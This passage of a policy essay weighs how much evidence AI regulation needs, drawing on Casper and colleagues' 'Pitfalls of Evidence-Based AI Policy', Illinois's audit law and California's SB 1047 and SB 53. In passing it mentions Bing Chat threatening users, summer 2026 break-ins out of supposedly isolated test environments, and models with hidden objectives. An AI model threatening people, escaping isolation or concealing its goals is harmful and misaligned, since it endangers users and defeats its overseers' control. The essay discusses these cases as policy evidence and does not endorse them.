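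*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation delays the rules that would produce the evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Subtle social effects are harder to measure than benchmark scores, so researchers find out less about them. A record without accidents is also misleading when the feared accident is rare. The Challenger space shuttle, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

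They also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation. In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", wording that is hard to distinguish from recent statements about AI. This shows that people can misuse the argument, which is a reason to ask who is making it, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. The same limit applies to their point that five of the seventeen authors of a prominent call for evidence-based policy had undisclosed ties to industry.

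Casper and colleagues separate two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers work, like compulsory nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 rules that would generate evidence, including registering large models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and commissioning outside risk assessments. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required the outside assessments in February 2025. Illinois's audits only partly match the proposal, because they cover compliance with a framework rather than the risks themselves.

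They also expect compulsory documentation to change behaviour. If courts can compare developers' safety records, each developer has a reason not to look careless. Without a duty to document, lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer might find what they wrote.

The case for waiting to regulate is stronger than its worst uses suggest. Rules are hard to repeal, and a rule based on a poor measure can direct safety staff towards the wrong work. All the new state laws for large models use computing power thresholds in some form, but these are an imperfect guide to danger, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. His argument has some merit, and Illinois has written a version of it into law by excluding risks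 from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. At a December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for small firms. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

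Casper and colleagues also understate the drawbacks of process rules when they call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible". That may be true of a registration form, but an audit costs far more, and paperwork that nobody challenges can do harm by reassuring people, as the Nimrod safety case did.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "evidence" for two different kinds of claim. "Release 7 blocks 99% of harmful requests" is a claim about a product, while "Requiring annual audits would prevent enough harm to justify the cost" is a claim about a rule. Developers make product claims about systems they control, so they can be expected to test them. Lawmakers often can't test their claims about rules without information that only developers have. Someone can therefore consistently demand strong evidence for product claims and accept much weaker evidence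 for claims about rules.

How strong the evidence for a rule must be depends on what the rule costs. Suppose ten companies each pay $1 million a year for an audit, and the catastrophe to be avoided would cost $1 billion, the financial threshold in the Illinois law. Counting only money, the audits pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than one percentage point (10 million / 1 billion). Someone who puts that chance at 5% needs the audits to prevent more than one catastrophe in five. Someone who puts it at 0.5% can't justify them on financial grounds even if they always work. A rule that delayed a model at a cost of $500 million would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points, so it needs much stronger evidence. If the catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the required reductions fall to 0.02 points for the audits and one point for the delay.

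The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of this sort mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. That is a fair objection to anyone who announces a figure of 5%. But the calculation can also start from the cost of a rule and find the probability at which the rule would be worth having. A sceptic then only has to say whether the danger is plausibly that likely, though some will still decline to answer.

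On this reading, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, but they also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, without saying what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is largely over whether governments should compel companies to supply that information. Newsom's record fits the distinction between highly committal policy and information-gathering. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly about plans and disclosure.

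The break-ins of summer 2026 refuted claims that particular test environments were isolated. They are also good evidence that developers' own checks can fail without the developers noticing, which is one premise of an audit rule. They are not evidence that an audit would have caught the fault. Nobody has yet measured whether compulsory AI audits reduce harm. Illinois will have a chance to find out, because its emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the Act. To do so, the state would need to record which faults the auditors found and which they missed.

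Separating the claims helps least with rules that make a claim about the product a condition of release. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model until its developer proves that the model has no hidden objectives. No developer can currently prove this, so the law would work as a ban, and lawmakers would need enough evidence to justify one.
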